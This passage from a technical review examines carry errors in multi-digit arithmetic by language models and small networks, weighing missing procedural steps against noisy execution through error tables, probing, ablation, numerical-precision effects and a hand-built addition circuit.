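| Numbers with the same hundreds and tens digits | 314 + 316 + 311 + 319 = 1260 | 99.98 | 99.15 | 97.07 |
| Result within 2 of a multiple of 1000 | 890 + 109 = 999 | 98.03 | 97.22 | 95.25 |

Long chains are in the set with results near a multiple of 1000. In 890 + 109, for example, all three columns add up to 9. The set with the largest carries mostly doesn't test long chains, because with two numbers, every column creates its own carry in about 70% of such sums, so one column of lookahead is enough.

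For sums of two numbers, the error rate is 0.01% with the largest carries but 1.97% near 1000, so reversing the digits does not seem to remove all of the difficulty with propagating columns. But a missing carry step would cause far more errors. A left-to-right method that looks ahead one column and leaves out uncertain carries would fail on nearly 60% of the sums near 1000.

The remaining 2% could come from imprecise steps at propagating columns, where the network has to use the digit it has just written. The networks also normally choose digits partly at random, which adds errors wherever more than one digit has a substantial probability. Zhao and colleagues didn't run these tests on networks that write answers in the usual digit order, so we can't tell how much reversal helped. The two-number results are also a weak test of carrying, because there are only a million possible sums, and a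 million random training examples, the number used for the main four-number network, would include about 63% of them.

### Carries in written working

A model that writes out its working can start with the units and still give its answer in the usual order. Carries become local only if the model writes down each column and its carry. Zhao and colleagues also tried working of the form 811 + 856 + 239 + 313 = 100(21) + 10(10) + 1(19) = 2219. This format gives the raw column sums, but the network still has to combine all the carries when it writes the first 2 of the answer. Training on this format didn't make the network learn the digits from the units upwards either.

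Olmo-3-7B-Instruct often writes its carries down. Dalton studied what the model does with them in four-digit sums, dividing the working into headings, bullet points and sentences, then looking for statements that add a carry from an earlier column, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6". Dalton calls such a statement and the earlier one that produces the carry a "carry episode". Of 192 sums, 51 had a clear episode and suitable passages for comparison.

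Dalton then blocked the model's attention to parts of the working while it wrote the rest. Hiding only the statement that used the carry disrupted the relevant digit about as much as hiding a random statement, presumably because the model could recover the carry from the previous statement. Hiding the whole episode had a larger effect. The table shows how many final answers were right when the model from each training stage continued the same working, which the final model had begun.

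| Training stage | Nothing hidden, % right | Random pair of statements hidden, % right | Carry episode hidden, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 92.9 | 89.3 | 57.1 |
| After training on preferences | 78.6 | 71.4 | 60.7 |
| Final model | 92.9 | 78.6 | 53.6 |

These percentages are all multiples of 1/28, so they seem to cover only 28 of the 51 sums. If so, the difference between hiding an episode and hiding a random pair is seven sums for the final model. Hiding an episode also changed digits in other columns and sometimes kept the model from finishing properly, so the missing carry may not be the only cause.

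A second experiment shows that written working can override a correct answer. Dalton took ten sums that both the earliest and the final model got right when answering directly, but that the earliest model had got wrong when it wrote out its working. When given that working in full, the earliest model repeated the wrong answer on all ten sums and the final model on seven. On the full set of 100 short sums, the earliest model's accuracy fell from 99% with no working to 89% when given its own working, and the final model's fell from 98% to 95%.

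The written working influences the result, but neither experiment shows that the written carry determines it. Blocking attention removes a carry without substituting another, and complete working includes the wrong digits as well as any wrong carries. A direct test would change a written "carry 1" to "carry 0", leave everything before it unchanged, and check whether the next digit drops by one. Dalton mostly failed to change carries inside the model, but those attempts don't answer the question because they left the text unchanged.

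### How often written carries go wrong

Writing out the steps of a multiplication still leaves room for carry mistakes, because models often add whole rows in one step. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 9872 + 86380 = 96252, which becomes 106252 if the leading column totals 10 instead of 9. Bie and colleagues found the same kind of close-carry error in long sums.

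Wu and colleagues examined the mistakes of small models trained to write out four-digit multiplication, then built a program to imitate those mistakes. When the program puts an error in an addition step, it makes a carry error half the time. They chose the proportions of errors that gave the best accuracy in a separate model, so this half is not a measured frequency. The program could reproduce 95% to 99% of the calculation errors in samples of 100 written solutions from each of three models, but that figure combines all six of its error types. The study therefore shows that carry errors are a recognisable kind of mistake in written multiplication, but not how common they are.

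Mistakes unrelated to carrying can matter more than carry errors. When Shen and colleagues trained a network to write out the column sums in addition and then tested it on longer numbers, it often left out digits. A longer carry chain wouldn't make that mistake more likely.

No published study appears to give error rates by carry-chain length solely for answers in which the model writes out its steps. Dalton reports accuracy by chain length, but combines these answers with direct ones and leaves out responses that never finished. It is therefore unknown whether long chains still cause extra errors when a language model writes down every carry.

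## Telling an incomplete procedure from noisy execution

Accuracy that falls as carry chains grow fits both an incomplete procedure and noisy execution. Telling them apart requires inputs on which they predict different errors. The simplest test looks at the column to the right of the digit the model is writing. A method with a lookahead of one column can fail only if that column has a raw sum of 9. Noise near a rounding boundary also causes errors when the raw sum is 8 and a carry comes in, or when it is 10 and no carry comes in. The calculations in this section are this reference's own unless credited to a study.

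### Six kinds of neighbouring column

The table covers digit positions away from both ends in sums of two long random numbers. One lookahead method leaves out every uncertain carry, and the other guesses. The noise is a normally distributed error in the carry potential, as in the model Wen and colleagues fitted.

| Next column | Total | Carry potential | Share of columns | Errors, lookahead of one, no carry by default | Errors, lookahead of one, guessing | Errors, noise of 0.05 | Errors, noise of 0.01 |
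|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw 8, no carry in | 8 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 4.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 0 |
| Raw 8, carry in | 9 | 0.9 to 1.0 | 4.5% | 0 | 0 | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Raw 9, no carry in | 9 | 0.9 to 1.0 | 5% | 0 | 50% | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Raw 9, carry in | 10 | 1.0 to 1.1 | 5% | 100% | 50% | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Raw 10, no carry in | 10 | 1.0 to 1.1 | 4.5% | 0 | 0 | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Raw 10, carry in | 11 | 1.1 to 1.2 | 4.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 0 |

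Noise affects propagating columns most because their potentials cluster near 1. With noise of 0.05, about 27% of close-carry errors should still fall on columns with a raw sum of 8 or 10. A lookahead of one would produce no errors in those columns. With noise of 0.01, the share drops to about 6%, so a more precise network is harder to distinguish from one with a missing step.

The published data don't separate these cases. Bie and colleagues sort errors by the column's total, which includes the incoming carry. A raw sum of 8 with a carry and a raw sum of 9 without one both count as 9, and a raw sum of 9 with a carry and a raw sum of 10 without one both count as 10. Bie and colleagues found 9,890 answers with a close-carry error across all their models, so sorting those answers again by raw sum would be a strong test. Wen and colleagues sort errors by carry potential, which merges the same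 cases.

One of Wen and colleagues' examples does separate an incomplete procedure from noisy execution. In 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401, Qwen3-4B added a spurious carry to the seventh digit of the answer. The column to the right has a raw sum of 7. With three numbers the incoming carry is at most 2, so that column's total can't exceed 9, and a lookahead of one is enough to rule out a carry. A short lookahead therefore doesn't explain this error. This single case doesn't show how common such errors are.

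A more direct test would compare sums with the same answer. The carry potential at the leading digit depends only on what the remaining digits add up to, so splitting the same total in different ways can change the chain length without changing the potential.

| Sum | Raw sums | Chain length (d) | Carry potential at the leading digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3554 + 2444 = 5998 | 5, 9, 9, 8 | 3 | 0.998 |
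| 3499 + 2499 = 5998 | 5, 8, 18, 18 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 3556 + 2446 = 6002 | 5, 9, 9, 12 | 3 | 1.002 |
| 3501 + 2501 = 6002 | 5, 10, 0, 2 | 1 | 1.002 |

If only the potential matters, a model should get the leading digit wrong equally often in two sums with the same answer. If the lookahead is short, the model should get that digit wrong only in sums with long chains. A real test would need many such pairs with varied digits, since repeated 9s and 0s may be easy or hard for other reasons.

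### A fixed rule with independent-looking errors

Bie and colleagues found that the first close-carry error in a sum falls roughly where it would if a model had the same independent chance of failing at every close carry. Noisy execution could explain this pattern, but a fixed rule can produce almost the same one.

A rule that treats every column with a raw sum of 9 as "no carry" fails when such a column receives a carry, which happens in 0.10 × 0.5 = 5% of columns. Close carries make up 19% of columns, so the rule fails on 5/19 of them, or about 26%.

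These failures are nearly independent. Reading from the left, the rule fails at the first close carry 26.3% of the time. If it gets that one right, it fails at the next 24.4% of the time, and the risk then stays at about 24.5%. The risk drops slightly because a correct close carry gives some information about the columns further right. The next table compares the rule with a geometric curve with p = 24.6%, which gives the same overall error rate on sums with 15 close carries.

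| Close carry at which the first error occurs | Fixed rule | Geometric curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 26.3% | 24.6% |
| Second | 17.9% | 18.6% |
| Third | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| Fifth | 7.8% | 7.9% |

Bie and colleagues gave each model 10,000 sums, of which about 430 should have exactly 15 close carries. With a sample of that size, the sampling error on the first figure is about two percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the rule and the curve.

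The rule only misses carries, whereas Bie and colleagues also found spurious ones. A different fixed rule produces both errors. It assumes a carry out of a 9-column whenever the upper digit is odd, as it is in half the digit pairs that add up to 9. The upper digit has nothing to do with the incoming carry, so this assumption is wrong half the time. This rule also fails on 26% of close carries, and its failures are exactly independent away from the ends of the number. Yet it is deterministic and gives the same wrong answer each time a problem is repeated.

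Few models fail as often as 26%, but a longer lookahead lowers the rate about tenfold per column.

| Lookahead | Close carries that fail | Sums with 15 close carries that come out right |
|---|---|---|
| One column | 26% | 1.4% |
| Two columns | 2.6% | about 70% |
| Three columns | 0.26% | about 97% |

A first-error curve therefore can't tell a small random risk from a rule that stops after two or three columns.

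### A fixed rule with a bathtub curve

Noise and a short lookahead could both produce the bathtub curve, in which errors concentrate where the carry potential is near a whole number. A short lookahead fails mostly there because uncertain columns put the potential near a whole number, so the curve is not clear evidence of noise.

Wen and colleagues fitted their curve to sums of three numbers. In such sums, the carry into a column is 1 about two thirds of the time, and 0 or 2 a sixth of the time each. A method that looks ahead one column therefore does best to treat a raw sum ending in 9 in that column as reaching the next multiple of ten once the carry is added, and a raw sum ending in 8 as falling short. It then fails on a sixth of these columns.

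| Distance of the potential from the nearest whole number | Errors, lookahead of one with the likelier carry | Errors, noise of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 32% | 34.5% |
| 0.05 | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.3% |

The fitted value of about 0.05 for Qwen3-4B is thus close to what a noise-free method would produce. But the method would get 5.8% of digits wrong with four numbers and 4.7% with five, while the fitted noise of 0.12 and 0.25 implies about 10% and 20%. The method also couldn't have made the error in the example with a raw sum of 7. So a lookahead of one probably doesn't fully explain Qwen3-4B's errors, though the shape of the curve isn't evidence against it.

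The same doubt applies to the partly trained addition network in which Wen and colleagues found a bathtub curve. Quirke and colleagues think one of these networks first learned a simple check of the next column and later added the full merging of labels. A network between those stages could show a bathtub curve because it has not yet learned the full merging.

### Noise that acts like a short lookahead

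The two explanations also overlap. A chain of length d leaves the potential within 10^(1−d) of 1, so each extra propagating column brings it ten times closer to the boundary, until the noise makes it impossible to tell which side it is on.

| Chain length (d) | Largest distance from 1 | Errors, noise of 0.05 | Errors, noise of 0.005 | Errors, lookahead of two, guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2% | 0.01% | 0 |
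| 2 | 0.1 | 25% | 1.2% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 47% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.001 | 49.7% | 47% | 50% |

With noise of 0.05, a network is close to guessing from d = 3 onwards. Its errors fall between those of a procedure that looks ahead one column and one that looks ahead two. Cutting the noise to a tenth of that shifts the whole error pattern one column further, as one more column of lookahead would.

The noisy network is still slightly sensitive to long chains. It is 0.4 percentage points more likely to add a carry for 35556 + 24447, where the potential is 1.0003, than for 35556 + 24442, where it is 0.9998. Detecting this difference from answers alone would take roughly 250,000 sums of each kind.

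Such a network is noisy by the definitions used so far, because it would be right on every input if its internal quantities were exact. But limited precision can also make it behave as if it were missing a part, with a fixed default on a class of inputs that one can specify in advance. Suppose it stores the carry potential as one number in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps about eight binary digits. Just below 1, neighbouring values in this format are 0.0039 apart, so 0.9998 and 1.0003 both round to exactly 1. Every chain from d = 4 onwards would then produce a carry, whether or not it should.

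More precision would allow longer chains, but any fixed format still fails when the chain is long enough. A network that labels each column as carry, no carry or uncertain avoids this problem because its labels stay equally far apart however long the chain is. It therefore seems best to judge noise and incompleteness separately. The network with a single stored potential is noisy in executing its own method, and that method is incomplete as a procedure for adding numbers of any length because it lacks a step that restores a clean value before the differences get too small.

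We can classify a particular model's failure by what would fix it. If the same weights give the right digit when computed more exactly, the failure is noise. If the deciding column has no effect on the model's internal estimate, the procedure is missing a part. In intermediate cases, reporting the chain length at which the carry becomes unreadable is more informative than choosing a label.

### An exact circuit that rounding can upset

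Two networks can serve as reference cases because the causes of their errors are known. Quirke and Barez's one-layer addition network lacks a step for carries that cross two or more propagating columns. The other network is a circuit that has every step but still makes carry errors.

Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, calculated this circuit's weights by formula instead of training them, then added them to two pretrained language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The circuit adds, subtracts and multiplies whole numbers of up to six digits, but the two numbers being multiplied can have at most seven digits in total.

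Both models represent each token as a list of 2,560 numbers. Sah lengthened the list by 1,140 in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen, and let the new weights act only on the new entries. In the added circuit, attention-like steps bring the digits of both operands to the equals sign, and MLP layers work out the columns and carries. The circuit then raises the score of each correct answer token in turn and switches off so that the language model can continue the sentence. It also stays off when the text isn't a problem it can handle, and it never switched on in 10,400 tests on other kinds of text.

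The main obstacle is that a language model rescales each token's list of numbers before every layer, by a factor the circuit doesn't know and which can vary more than 250-fold. Sah's solution is to store a reference value of 1 next to each quantity. If the unknown factor is λ, the circuit sees r = λ and v = λx, and it can recover x as v/r. MLP layers can't divide directly, but they can use the identity

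(12/π²) ∫ SiLU(−eᵘr) × (−eᵘv) du = v/r,

where SiLU(s) = s/(1 + e^(−s)) is the function these layers already apply, and the integral runs over all values of u. The circuit replaces the integral with a sum over a few dozen neurons, whose scales rise in steps of about 1.7. In exact arithmetic, the spacing of the scales adds a relative error of less than 0.001%.

The circuit finds a carry by comparing a column's total with thresholds at 9.5, 19.5, 29.5 and so on. Correct totals are whole numbers, so each is at least 0.5 away from the nearest threshold. An error in the total can change the carry only if it is at least that large.

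Sah proved that for totals of up to 81, the error in 32-bit arithmetic stays below 0.15, so the carries are always right. In bfloat16, the worst-case error at 81 is 1.43, and the carries are guaranteed to be right only for totals of up to 28. Neighbouring bfloat16 values between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, which is also the distance between a correct total and the threshold.

Sah tested 1,200 problems in bfloat16 and traced every failure through the circuit. In the version that writes one digit at a time, each model got seven wrong.

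| Cause of failure | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding changed a carry | 5 | 0 |
| The circuit was right, but the language model added more digits | 1 | 7 |
| The circuit didn't switch on | 1 | 0 |

All five carry errors were in multiplications, and they affected about 1% of products. Granite added an extra carry in one case, writing 5923 instead of 5913, and dropped a carry in another, giving 4262 × 59 as 251448 instead of 251458. It gave −348 × 29 as −9082 instead of −10092 because one lost carry spread through the next columns. Granite answered all five correctly in 32-bit arithmetic.

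No sums failed this way. Sah doesn't explain why, but adding two numbers produces totals of at most 19, well inside the guaranteed range, while the products that failed involved totals between 32 and 81. Qwen avoided the problem because its tokens hold single digits, which the circuit reads as exact zeros and ones. Granite's tokens hold up to three digits, so their values can reach 999, and rounding distorts them slightly.

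The same weights also made different errors on different machines. On 600 further problems, the circuit in Granite got every answer right on an Apple chip but got two wrong on an Nvidia A100. Quirke and Barez's network, by contrast, misses every carry that its rule doesn't cover, and greater numerical precision would not fix this.

Noisy execution can also be as damaging as a missing step, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that a step is missing. Sah spaced the neurons' scales more widely, which makes each division less exact but removes no step. Accuracy on 150 problems fell from 100% to 30% in Granite and 47% in Qwen. In a simulation of a similar circuit for division, all 10,000 answers were right in 32-bit arithmetic, but only 56% were right in bfloat16.

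Extreme imprecision can remove part of the circuit entirely. When Sah stored the circuit's weights in 8 or 4 bits, the smallest scales became zero, which removed the neurons that used them. The resulting errors were 37 and 81, but the circuit can only tolerate errors below 0.5.

The circuit shows what errors look like when noise causes nearly all of them, but it doesn't show what causes errors in ordinary models. Wen and colleagues ran their models in bfloat16. Rounding a potential just below 1 to that format changes it by at most 0.002, a small fraction of the 0.05 noise level they fitted, although many roundings can add up. Rerunning the problems the models got wrong in 32-bit arithmetic would show how much of the noise comes from rounding. If the errors remained, the cause would have to be imprecise learned weights or a missing step in the procedure.

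### Matched pairs and changed digits

Matched pairs, which differ only in whether the deciding column sends a carry, show how far a model can follow a chain but not why it stops. In Mistral-7B the two cases become almost indistinguishable at d = 4, but noise of 0.05 would have the same effect. Noise can even look like a fixed default. Because the two sums differ in only one digit, the network's internal error may be nearly the same in both and push both to the same side of the boundary.

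Changing the digits while keeping the raw column sums is more informative. For example, 35556 + 24447 and 42835 + 17168 both have raw column sums of 5, 9, 9, 9 and 13, and both come to 60003. A method that uses only these sums treats the two problems alike, so a missing step should make it fail on both or neither. With noise, the internal error can differ between the two problems, so the model may get only one right. But a rule that depends on individual digits, like the one with the odd upper digit, can also produce this mixed result. A mixed result therefore rules out only those incomplete procedures that use column sums alone.

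### Repeated and rephrased prompts

Repeating a prompt under greedy decoding normally gives the same digits, although batching and hardware can change them. Sah found that unmodified Granite solved 41 of 60 word problems one at a time and 42 in batches of eight. If batching or hardware changes an answer, that answer must have been nearly tied with another. A stable answer is only weak evidence against noisy execution, since the internal error may depend mostly on the numbers in the problem and so recur when the prompt is repeated.

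Rephrasing the question changes the internal values more. If each rephrasing produced a completely new error, a model with normally distributed noise would correct about 71% of its wrong carries on a second attempt, while an incomplete procedure would fail on the same sums again. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts, and none gave significantly better accuracy. However, accuracy is an average, so prompts with the same accuracy could still fail on different sums.

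Wen and colleagues come closer to this test. When a probe disagreed with the model's digit, they told the model that the step looked incorrect and asked for a redo. This repaired only 0.08% of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits, compared with 17.6% of Gemma-3-4B-IT's. Their other figures imply that the probe flagged about a third of the errors, so if errors were independent noise on each attempt, redoing the flagged steps would have repaired roughly a quarter of all errors. Gemma's rate isn't far below that, but the prompt also made 8.7% of its correct digits wrong and may simply have made it more likely to change its answers.

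Qwen3-4B's errors were clearly not independent across attempts, but this doesn't show that its procedure lacks a step, because the second attempt had access to the first. Wen and colleagues suspect that the stored activations from the first attempt kept influencing the model. A cleaner test would ask for each sum in many wordings, each in a separate conversation, and count the sums that fail every time.

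### Agreement between models

Two models can fail on the same sums without lacking the same step, because noise is more likely to cause errors in any model when a sum has potentials near a boundary. For example, if two models have independent noise of 0.05, each gets about 4% of digits wrong, but when one gets a digit wrong, the other does too about 29% of the time. Agreement has to be well above that level to suggest a shared rule. Models that fail on different sums may still lack the same step, since two models with the same short lookahead can have opposite defaults.

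Agreement on the kind of error is even weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues examined the mistakes of fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models in written-out multiplication and used one category of carry error for both, in which a column total of 9 becomes 10 or the reverse. Both models therefore make close-carry errors, as both explanations predict, but they may not make them on the same problems.

The wrong digit can sometimes rule out both explanations. Bolton and colleagues found that most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits in products had the correct parity. An off-by-one carry would have changed the parity, whether it came from a missing step or from noise.

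### Carries in the activations and ablation

If a probe can read the correct carry from a model's activations when the model writes the wrong digit, that suggests the model has a carry step but doesn't prove it, because the probe may be computing a carry that the model never calculated.

Wen and colleagues' breakdown of repairs adds to this doubt. At the fifth digit, 657 of Qwen3-4B's 705 errors were off by one. Their method repaired 96 of these (15%) and 12 of the other 48 (25%). They point out that most of the repaired errors were off by one, but so were most errors overall. If the method mainly recovered intact carries, it should have repaired a larger share of the off-by-one errors than of the rest. The group of 48 is small, so the difference between the two rates may be due to chance.

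Another of their results is better explained by noise. Among wrong answers, the activations lay near the boundary between neighbouring digits when the raw-sum probe still gave the right raw sum, and were scattered otherwise. This suggests that many off-by-one errors are near-ties inside the model. But a guess about an uncertain carry could also leave the model near a tie, so the result doesn't show that the model had used all the columns it needed.

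In the fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, disabling the new attention heads reduced accuracy on long carry chains to about chance but left accuracy on short ones intact, so the model had a separate step for long chains. Failing to find such a step through ablation is weaker evidence that it is missing, because it may be spread over many components or have a backup. Quirke and Barez's claim of a missing step is convincing because it rests on an account of what each head reads rather than on a failed search. That account predicts which sums fail, which digits are wrong and, on random sums, nearly the exact error rate.

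### What a successful repair shows

When Wang and colleagues strengthened attention to the deciding column, accuracy on sums with a carry rose, so the models could make some use of that column. But the intervention specified which column to attend to, so the gain doesn't show that the models could have found it on their own.

Raju and Netrapalli's step-by-step prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied a complete procedure, so it also can't show whether the methods the model used before were complete.

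Retraining changes the network, so higher accuracy could come from a new step or from more precise execution of existing ones. Telling these apart requires looking at what changed inside the network. The fine-tuned Gemma2-2B gained attention heads that find the deciding column, which is good evidence that the original model had no such step. If the original model had already had these heads and fine-tuning had only sharpened them, noise would be the better explanation. Running unchanged weights at higher numerical precision avoids this ambiguity because it adds neither information nor steps, so if it fixes an error, the model already had the procedure.
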